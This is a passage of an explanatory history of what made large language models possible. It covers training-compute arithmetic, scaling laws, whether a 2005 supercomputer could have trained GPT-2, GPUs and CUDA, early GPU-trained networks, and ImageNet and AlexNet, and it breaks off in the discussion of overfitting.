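# Graphics processors, large datasets and early scaling results as preconditions for large language models

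## What does a large neural network need, and could one have been trained in 2005?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building one takes a great deal of arithmetic and text, and before the 2010s few people could justify the cost of getting enough of either. Graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games, made the arithmetic cheap. The web supplied the text, and cloud companies began to rent out chips by the thousand. Researchers also found that errors fall predictably as networks and datasets grow. The Chinese search company Baidu published measurements of this in 2017, and the American laboratory OpenAI published its own for language models in 2020. People still dispute whether these conditions made large language models likely no matter who led the work, or whether OpenAI produced them years earlier than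 others would have.

### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results to the next layer. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has about a million parameters, one for each connection. A network's size is its total number of parameters. Their values start out random, and training adjusts them.

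The inputs to a language model represent text, which a program first cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that comes next in the training text, so nobody had to label the data by hand, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL*, a reference page for the largest version of the model.

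Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Guessing uniformly at random among 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, the programmer Thomas (2026) measured a loss of about 3.5 for the smallest GPT-2 on held-back text, the same as a model that always gives the right token a one in 33 chance.

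Training consists of many small corrections to the network's parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the network (the forward pass) and calculates the loss. It then works backwards through the layers (the backward pass) to calculate whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. It shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI made 250,000 such corrections to a typical model, each based on about half a million tokens.

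### How much arithmetic, and what it buys

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so it costs 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives the reason: for each layer the computer has to find how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each of these takes roughly as much work as the forward pass did. That makes 6 FLOP in all:

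training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A network with one million parameters that trains on 20 million tokens therefore needs about 6 × 1,000,000 × 20,000,000 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴. If it trains on the same text twice, every token counts twice. The rule is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers and some computation that grows with the length of the passage, because both are small in large models.

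The return on all this arithmetic follows a power law. Two quantities obey a power law when multiplying one of them by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that, given plenty of data and enough training, the loss *L* of a language model depends on its number of parameters *N* like this:

*L* = (*K* / *N*)^0.076

Here *K* is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

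On an ordinary graph, this relation is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it is a straight line, because taking logarithms of both sides turns the exponent into a slope: log *L* = 0.076 log *K* − 0.076 log *N*. Someone who has trained several small models can extend the line to estimate the loss of a model ten times larger before paying to train it. The trend is not guaranteed to continue, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected the line to flatten before the loss reached zero.

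### Three meanings of "precondition"

Someone who calls cheap chips or web text a precondition of large language models could be making any of three claims.

- **Necessary:** without it, nobody could have built such models at all.
- **Sufficient:** once it was in place, such models would have followed, whoever happened to be working on them.
- **Hastening:** without it, the same models would have come later or cost more.

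Evidence for one of these claims may not affect the others. For example, proof that GPT-2 was impossible without graphics processors would not settle whether anyone who owned them was bound to build GPT-2.

Necessity also depends on the date and the budget. A laboratory with $50,000 to spend may need a cheap chip that a government with a supercomputer can do without. For the history of language models, the most useful definition of a precondition is therefore something without which people could not have built large models when they did and at the cost they did, even if it was not enough to cause them.

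### BlueGene/L and GPT-2

In *Why Didn't We Get GPT-2 in 2005?*, the blogger Dynomight (2023) asked whether the fastest computer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2. The essay dates the model to 2018, but OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI trained the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

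OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute, so Dynomight collected four estimates. The lowest, 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, comes from the formula above and assumes a single pass through the text, although GPT-2 made several. An unsourced claim that training took two days on 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips would put the total at 8 × 10²⁰. A later model of the same size, which its developers trained on fourteen times as much data, took about 2.5 × 10²¹. Sevilla and colleagues give the same figure for GPT-2, but Dynomight could not work out how they reached it. Dynomight settled on 10²¹.

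Much of the uncertainty is about the number of passes over the data. Thomas estimates that 40 gigabytes is about 10 billion tokens, so one pass would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the largest GPT-2, half of Dynomight's single-pass figure. A total of 10²¹ FLOP would then correspond to eleven passes. Thomas's own guess, which he admits is shaky, is 42 passes, for a total of 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The hardware gives a separate check on the figure of 10²¹ FLOP. According to Hugging Face, one of GPT-2's creators wrote on Reddit that training took 168 hours on 32 TPUv3 chips, which conflicts with the claim about 256 chips. To perform 10²¹ FLOP in that time, each of the 32 chips would have had to average 52 teraflops (trillion operations per second). Epoch AI puts the average peak speed of the chips in 2018 research papers at 110 teraflops for the 16-bit arithmetic common in large training runs. The required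 speed is a little under half of that, and large training runs usually reach 30 to 50% of peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The round figure of 10²¹ is therefore believable, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The computer in Dynomight's example is BlueGene/L, which IBM and the US Department of Energy installed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It led the world ranking in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) with 131,072 processors and a speed of 280.6 teraflops, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. No other machine had passed 100 teraflops. At that speed, BlueGene/L would take about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days, to perform 10²¹ FLOP.

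A real training run would have been slower. The 280.6 teraflops are a score on Linpack, the standard supercomputer benchmark, and the theoretical peak was 367. Working programs lose time while processors wait for memory and for one another. *Keeping an Eye on the Prize* (Hazi, 2007) reports that the most any scientific program had sustained on BlueGene/L was 101.7 teraflops, during a seven-hour simulation of molten metal solidifying. The same program had reached only 75 teraflops on its first run across the full machine, before specialists tuned the routines that multiply small matrices. Neural network training also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so 101.7 teraflops seems a fair guess at what a skilled team could have achieved.

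| Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Days at 280.6 teraflops | Days at 101.7 teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁰ | Formula, one pass through the text | 8 | 22 |
| 8 × 10²⁰ | Unsourced claim about hardware | 33 | 91 |
| 10²¹ | Dynomight's round figure | 41 | 114 |
| 2.5 × 10²¹ | Sevilla and colleagues | 103 | 285 |

Even the slowest of these runs would have ended in 2006 if it had begun in November 2005. At least one machine in the world was therefore fast enough to train a model of GPT-2's size without cheap graphics processors.

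The table, however, covers only one successful run by people who already know what to do. It leaves out the failed experiments that came before. It also assumes methods that nobody had in 2005, including the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, and Adam, a procedure for deciding how far to move each parameter at each step. In January 2026 a model from nanochat, a small open-source training program, narrowly beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after only 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times less than 10²¹, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. A faster chip does not change the number of operations, so the reduction must come from better methods and better text. With the knowledge and data of 2026, BlueGene/L could have trained such a model in five days. A team with only the methods of 2005 would presumably have needed far more than 10²¹ FLOP, if it could have matched GPT-2 at all.

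### Why nobody tried

Nobody had invented large language models, and Livermore's business was nuclear weapons. Dynomight accepts both explanations but finds them unsatisfying, because they leave open why nobody had invented the models and why nobody was building supercomputers for language.

Dynomight attributes the delay to uncertainty. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, its engineers knew the physics and could plan towards a distant goal. Researchers who worked on language models in 2000 did not know how to improve them, what a much better one would cost, how long it would take or how good it would be. So they moved in small steps. Cheaper computing allowed more experiments, good results drew in more people and money, and those people had further ideas. Dynomight imagines a civilisation that has to rebuild 2005 technology from nothing, and whose only knowledge of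 language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight thinks this civilisation would build one sooner than we did, but concedes that this is debatable.

The thought experiment gives good reason to think that knowing the reward speeds up the work, but weaker reason to think that such knowledge could replace cheap hardware. The survivors would still have to discover something like the transformer by trial and error, and at 2005 prices very few of them could afford the experiments.

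A reader commented on the essay that there may also not have been enough suitable text. OpenAI chose its web pages from years of links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up, but Reddit opened only in 2005. Storing 40 gigabytes was no obstacle by then, but somebody would have had to find that much readable prose online and separate it from the junk without those votes. Dynomight's calculation covers only the arithmetic, not whether anyone could have collected the text.

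The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes an Epoch AI simulation in which chips from 2012 could also have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's much larger model of 2023, but at a far higher cost.

By 2019 training a large neural network had become much cheaper. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in chip rental, by nanochat's estimate, and a well-funded laboratory can spend that much on an experiment that might fail. In 2005 the same run would have taken about four months on the world's fastest computer, BlueGene/L, which Livermore used for the American nuclear weapons programme. At the 1,433 kilowatts that TOP500 lists for the machine, the run would have used about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. BlueGene/L could probably have done the arithmetic, but nobody could have given Livermore a good reason to interrupt its weapons work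 for that long.

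## Why did graphics processors suit neural networks, and what did CUDA change?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Drawing video game scenes takes that kind of work, and so does calculating a layer of a neural network.

### A layer as a matrix multiplication

A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, or weights, three for each output. The weights might be 2, 0 and 1 for output 1, and 1, 3 and −1 for output 2. To run two examples through the layer, the computer pairs each set of weights with each example, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products.

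| | Example A: 1, 2, 3 | Example B: 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (weights 2, 0, 1) | 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×0 + 0×1 + 1×4 = 4 |
| Output 2 (weights 1, 3, −1) | 1×1 + 3×2 − 1×3 = 4 | 1×0 + 3×1 − 1×4 = −1 |

This is matrix multiplication. The weights form one grid of numbers, with a row for each output. The examples form another, with a column each, and the product is the grid of four results. The non-linear step is then applied to each result separately. A common version replaces negative numbers with zero, so −1 becomes 0 and the other three results stay the same.

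None of the four results depends on another, so four people could work them out at the same time. Twelve people could each do one multiplication, and only the additions would have to wait. When a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs processes 1,000 examples together, it produces a million results from a billion multiplications, all of which could in principle happen at once. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine the errors with the weights and with the inputs.

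Some of the work in training must happen in order. Each layer needs the results of the layer before it, and each update to the parameters starts from the values left by the previous update. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explained that these dependencies made it hard to divide training among many ordinary processors by giving each a share of the examples. The parallel work had to happen within each update, in very small pieces.

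Matrix multiplication also reuses each number many times. In the layer with 1,000 inputs, the two grids together hold two million numbers, and each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. A chip that keeps those numbers close to its arithmetic circuits can spend most of its time calculating instead of waiting for memory.

### Many simple cores

A central processing unit (CPU) has a few complex cores that each work through a program step by step. Much of the chip consists of caches, which hold copies of data near the cores, and circuits that control the order of instructions. GPU designers use more of the transistors for arithmetic. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, the card that Raina and colleagues used, has 240 simple cores in 30 groups of eight. Each group shares 16 kilobytes of very fast memory. All the cores can also reach the card's one gigabyte of main memory, at about 100 gigabytes per second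 if neighbouring cores read neighbouring numbers.

A program for such a card divides its work into thousands of threads, each of which might calculate one result in the grid. When some threads are waiting for data, the cores switch to others whose data has arrived, so they stay busy without a large cache. The similar GTX 285 has a theoretical peak of 1,063 gigaflops (billion operations per second), according to *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009).

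CPUs of the time had less room for improvement. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) found in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that the instructions that let a CPU core process several numbers together could make training at most four times faster. The training data was also too large for any CPU cache of the time, since the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, take up almost 50 megabytes.

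A GPU's weak point is its slow connection to the rest of the computer. Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving the numbers on and off the card. The 0.5% must be too low, because two billion operations would take a GTX 285 nearly 2 milliseconds even at its theoretical peak. But transfers would still have taken about nine tenths of the time. The remedy is to keep the parameters on the card throughout training and send the examples in large batches.

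### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

Before CUDA, a GPU accepted only drawing commands, but programmers could supply a pixel shader, a short program that the GPU runs once for every pixel to work out its colour. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used a pixel shader to calculate a layer of a network. They stored the weights as one image and the inputs as another, then told the GPU to draw a rectangle over the whole screen. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, the shader multiplied row *i* of the weights by column *j* of the inputs and wrote the sum as the pixel's colour, so the finished image was the product of the two matrices. A further drawing pass applied the non-linear step, and the resulting image became the input of the next layer.

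Oh and Jung's network searched images for text, and an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro card ran it about 20 times as fast as a CPU. By their timings, nearly nine tenths of the card's time went into preparing the images that held the numbers for its calculations. The speed-up applied only to using a finished network, since they did not train one on the card.

Training was harder. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard rejected decision trees, support vector machines and several other methods because these needed too much access to memory. They chose a neural network and wrote about twenty shaders for it. A shader cannot read its neighbours' results, so even adding up a row of products took several drawing passes. With 1,000 units in its middle layer, the network trained 3.3 times as fast on an Nvidia card as with ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's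 mathematics library made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU. An ATI card ran seven times as fast as the ordinary code but stored numbers with too little precision to register small corrections, and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) sped up convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and use the same weights at every position. They copied each patch of the image into a column of a large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication applied every filter to every patch. With this method and a good matrix library, the CPU version ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as before. The GPU version required rewriting the whole program as drawing commands. It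 ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU version, which made it perhaps a third faster than the improved one.

### What CUDA offered

Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, and Cireşan and colleagues date its first version to 2007. With CUDA, a programmer writes a function, called a kernel, in a slightly extended version of C and states how many threads should run it. Threads belong to blocks, which could hold up to 512 threads each, according to Scherer and Behnke. Threads in the same block can exchange numbers through the fast shared memory and wait for one another, which pixel shaders could not do.

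In 2008, Tramel wrote a CUDA kernel for a layer with 64 inputs, later published in *CUDA Perceptron in 2008*. One block handles each output, and each of its 64 threads multiplies one input by one weight and puts the product in shared memory. The threads then add the products in pairs, which leaves 32 sums, then 16, and after six rounds the total. Before CUDA, Steinkraus and colleagues had needed separate drawing passes for such a sum.

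In 2006 Dan Cireşan, then a doctoral student in Romania, considered using a GPU's drawing commands to speed up a program that finds lines in images, but decided it would take too long, as he recalls in an interview for NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight*. In 2008 he was running thesis experiments on 20 computers and still had to keep his networks small. His adviser bought a GTX 280 the week it went on sale, and Cireşan spent much of that summer rewriting his code in CUDA. He found the learning curve very steep, but after several days he had made one routine 20 times faster. *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008) records that Keechul Jung, who had programmed a GPU by drawing rectangles in 2004, also adopted CUDA.

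### Why games paid for it

A researcher could not have paid to develop such a chip. Steinkraus and colleagues write that special hardware for machine learning usually ended in disaster, and at least one of them had seen several such projects fail. The machines were expensive and unreliable, had little software and became obsolete within a few years, and other researchers couldn't repeat the results because they didn't own the hardware. A top graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500 in 2005 because manufacturers sold so many to gamers. Each new generation also ran existing programs faster. Steinkraus and colleagues had doubled their speed with their last upgrade, and Cireşan's group later made its program two to three times as fast by moving from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480.

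CUDA was a gamble by Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use it for weather simulation or oil exploration, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Investors disliked the cost, which ran to billions of dollars. Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value by the end of 2008, though the financial crisis must explain part of that. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher in Toronto, told a conference audience of a thousand to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused.

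Some of the people who made large models possible were not working on AI. Gamers' purchases funded the development of graphics processors, and Nvidia opened the chips to other programs for customers outside both gaming and AI. Cheap hardware for neural networks would therefore have existed by 2008 even if no AI laboratory had asked for it.

### From weeks to a day

Raina and colleagues at Stanford tried CUDA on two kinds of model that learn from unlabelled data. The first, a deep belief network, stacks layers that each learn to model the activity of the layer below. To train a layer, the computer calculates its activity from an example, reconstructs the example from that activity and adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The second, sparse coding, describes each small piece of an image as a combination of a few building blocks from a large set, which had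 1,024 in their tests.

"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) compared how long a GTX 280 graphics processor and a dual-core CPU took to process a million examples for single layers of a deep belief network. The CPU ran a highly tuned matrix library, which makes this a fairer test than most.

| Parameters in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
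| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups to big matrices keeping more of the GPU busy. But their timings suggest that the increase from 16-fold to 68-fold came more from the CPU slowing down than from the GPU becoming more efficient. Between the layers with 4.2 and 36.9 million parameters, the GPU's time per parameter fell by about 15%, while the CPU's rose 3.6-fold, perhaps because the larger matrices no longer fitted in its cache. The GPU's advantage was greatest for the large models that researchers had been unable to train.

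The speedup was smaller for other designs. When each group of units was connected to only one patch of the image, the calculation broke up into many small matrices and the GPU was about 10 times as fast. This was still enough to train a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters in around a day instead of several weeks. The published deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues list for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. For sparse coding, they had to invent a method in which each thread computes one coefficient, and it ran 5 to 15 times as fast as the best existing program.

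Scherer and Behnke reported even larger speedups for convolutional networks later that year. Training one of their largest networks on one image took 34 milliseconds on a GTX 285 and 3.75 seconds on a CPU. Across their tests, the GPU was 95 to 115 times as fast. However, their CPU program used only one thread, which left most of a modern processor idle. Raina and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how much a careful programmer gained by using a GPU.

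### Cireşan's networks

Cireşan moved to IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where he and his colleagues used GPUs to test whether an old method had failed only for lack of computing power. Their 2010 network was a plain stack of fully connected layers with 12.1 million weights, trained by ordinary backpropagation (the backward pass followed by a correction). Researchers widely regarded such deep networks as hard to train. The team distorted the MNIST digits anew before every pass, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. After 114.5 hours on one GTX 280, it misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best previous result, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

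The GPU ran the network's forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU, so the same training would have taken a CPU around six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". One benchmark of small grey digits is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and reducing the error rate from 0.39% to 0.35% means four fewer mistakes. But they did show that a method from the 1980s could beat newer ones once it had enough computing power.

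In 2011 the group moved on to convolutional networks. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reports that GPUs were 10 times as fast as CPUs for small networks and 60 times as fast for very large ones. For a large network, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

These networks began to win contests. At the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark in 2011, competitors had to sort 12,630 images of road signs into 43 types. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, the organisers' report, give these results:

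- Cireşan's team: 99.46% correct
- the best human participant: 99.22%
- the average of 32 people: 98.84%
- the next best program, another convolutional network: 98.31%
- a simple linear method with hand-designed features: 95.68%

The winning entry averaged the answers of many networks, each taking about two hours to train, for a total of about 50 hours. It made about 68 mistakes, compared with about 99 for the best human participant. That person classified small, often blurred cropped images without the context a driver would have, so the comparison is weak evidence about driving. The linear method's result also shows how much a CPU could do on an easy problem. The GPUs accounted for much of the last four percentage points of accuracy.

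Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on these networks with Cireşan, says in SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021) that they won every contest they entered in 2011 and 2012, four in a row between 15 May 2011 and 10 September 2012. Nvidia's list of Cireşan's prizes for those years includes contests on handwritten Chinese characters, road signs, microscope images of nerve tissue, and dividing cells in breast tissue. The last of the four ended weeks before AlexNet, a GPU-trained network from Toronto, won a much larger contest and changed researchers' minds.

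### Were GPUs necessary?

Google trained a larger network than any of these without GPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011, presented at a conference in 2012) describes a network with one billion parameters that learned from 10 million unlabelled frames of YouTube videos. The team trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total, and spread each copy of the network over 169 machines. One unit in the trained network could tell faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Another unit responded to cats, which made the project famous.

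In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) describe the software behind it, which can spread training over thousands of machines. Their cluster also trained a medium-sized speech model to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU needed. An organisation with enough CPUs could therefore do without GPUs and still finish sooner than one with a single GPU.

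A year later a group at Stanford and Nvidia matched the scale of Google's network using GPUs. The group included Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Google project. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes their cluster, which they built from ordinary commercial parts, with four GeForce GTX 680 gaming cards in each machine and fast connections between machines. The Register (2013) compared the cost of the two systems.

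| | Google | Stanford and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days |
| Approximate hardware cost | $1 million | $20,000 |

With 16 machines the Stanford system could also train a network of more than 11 billion parameters.

On these figures, each GPU did the work of more than 1,300 CPU cores. Chip speed cannot explain the whole gap, since the best result of Raina and colleagues made a GPU equal to about 145 cores of its own generation. Google's cores probably spent much of their time passing numbers between machines. By 2013, researchers were also designing networks to fit the chip, and the Stanford network differed from Google's. Its designers arranged neighbouring units in blocks that took input from the same patch of the image, so that the GPU could work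 on dense matrices. Their code had reached 300 gigaflops without this change, on cards capable of more than 1,000, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 890 with it.

A network with a billion parameters could be trained without GPUs, but GPUs allowed more people to train one. Coates and colleagues thought that most researchers in the field could not afford Google's 1,000 machines. A university group could find $20,000 in a grant, and a student could buy a single gaming card.

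Cheap hardware also let researchers fail and try again. In 2011 Cireşan and colleagues trained one of their large networks 100 times from different random starting points to see how much the results varied. At about five passes per run and 35 minutes per pass, this would take about 290 hours, or 12 days, on one GPU. On a CPU, which was 60 times slower, it would have taken about two years. Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor Hinton built AlexNet using two gaming cards.

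For some years these researchers also had to be expert programmers. Cireşan wrote all his own GPU code because no library for convolutional networks existed in 2008. Coates and colleagues suggested that someone might package their solutions for others to use. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of tuned GPU routines for convolution and other common steps in a neural network, which researchers could use instead of writing their own. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) reported that by December of that year many programmers were using Chellapilla and colleagues' method, which turns convolution into one large matrix multiplication. They preferred it because almost every kind of computer already had a fast routine for multiplying matrices.

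Owning a card was not enough, however. Tramel was a master's student when he wrote his CUDA program, which ran networks faster than a CPU did. He dropped the project because he had no funding and no supervisor who worked on machine learning. He also thinks the project came too early, since hardly anyone then had enough data to train a useful network. One of his professors had told him the field was dead.

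## What did ImageNet show, and where did language models get their data?

Tramel was right that hardly anyone had enough data. In 2008 the standard collections of labelled photographs held thousands or tens of thousands of images, few enough for a network with millions of parameters to memorise. ImageNet, a database that grew to 14 million labelled photographs, removed this obstacle for computer vision, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Language models learn from ordinary text without labels, and GPT-2 was not trained on any ImageNet photographs, so any contribution ImageNet made to language models was indirect.

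### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and got an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, according to *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* (Schwarz, 2025). Fellbaum had spent twenty years on WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, defines each set and links it to broader and narrower ones, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". It has about 80,000 noun sets. Li decided to use these as categories and to find 500 to 1,000 photographs for each.

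*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that collected candidate images by sending the synonyms for each category to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the program also sent longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category.

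Most of the candidates were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at about 10%. Mammals did better, at 26%, but the figure ranged from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 4% for walruses and less for some obscure species, according to Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*. Somebody therefore had to look at every picture. Li's slides estimate the work for 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidates each, three people to check each candidate and half a second per look:

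40,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 0.5 seconds = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

This assumes one person who never sleeps. Ten students working 40 hours a week would have needed about eight years.

In the summer of 2008 the ImageNet team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people to do small tasks online. Workers saw a page of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and clicked on the ones that matched. Some workers did not read the definition, so they could misunderstand categories such as "keyboard", which in one WordNet sense is a board with hooks for keys. The team added a short quiz to catch these workers.

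Workers also made mistakes and disagreed with one another, so several people voted on each picture. For every category, the team first asked at least ten people to vote on each picture in a sample, then used the results to estimate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers kept voting on each remaining picture until the probability passed a fixed threshold. An independent group later checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct.

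ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the eventual total as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that 49,000 workers from 167 countries contributed to it.

Accounts differ on how many candidate images workers sorted. Li (2013), in *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd*, reports that they looked at more than 160 million images and made more than 550 million yes-or-no decisions. In a talk transcribed on digitalcast.jp, she said that they had sorted nearly a billion images. The team may have downloaded that many, but 550 million decisions could not have covered a billion images even once. For 160 million images, they average between three and four per image, which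 fits the voting system. The team kept about one in eleven of those 160 million images.

As with graphics cards, other people had already paid for the expensive parts of ImageNet. The photo-sharing site Flickr held more than 3 billion photographs by 2009, search engines had indexed the web for their own customers, and Amazon had built its marketplace for other kinds of work. Many of Li's colleagues did not think the project was worth doing. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI. The conference that accepted the 2009 paper had it presented as a poster rather than a talk.

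### The contest

The team started an annual contest in 2010 to get people to use the data. The contest used only 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images. With validation and test images included, the 2012 set had 1,431,167 images, about a tenth of ImageNet. Histories often confuse the contest's images with the full collection.

Entrants trained their programs on the labelled images, then ran them on test images whose labels the organisers withheld. A program could name five categories for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images whose correct label was not among the five. This lenient rule made sense because many photographs contain more than one object.

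The first two contests were disappointing. The winner in 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the winner in 2011 did only slightly better. Both used support vector machines, an established method for finding boundaries between categories. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too hard for existing algorithms.

### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet passed the pixels of a photograph through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. Its design was similar to that of the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting, but it had 60 million parameters, whereas LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000.

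The GTX 580, a gaming card, had three gigabytes of memory, too little for a network of this size. The team therefore split the network between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers to limit communication time. Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images over five to six days, or between 200 and 250 images a second.

The paper reports several results on the 2012 contest data.

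| Program | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up in the contest | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| One network with an extra layer, trained first on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| Average of five AlexNet networks | 16.4% |
| Average of those five and two trained first on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

The last row is the winning entry, and its 15.3% error is the figure most histories give for AlexNet. That entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%, still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's. This comparison understates the method's advantage, because the runner-up also averaged several classifiers.

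Training first on the full ImageNet collection also seems to have helped. The network trained this way had an error rate 1.6 points lower than the ordinary AlexNet's, but it also had an extra layer, so the improvement cannot be credited to the data alone.

### Why 60 million parameters needed a million labels

A network with many parameters and few examples can overfit, meaning that it memorises the training images and then fails on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain the danger by counting bits. A label for one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, because log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. The 1.2 million labels in the contest set therefore carry about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five parameters.

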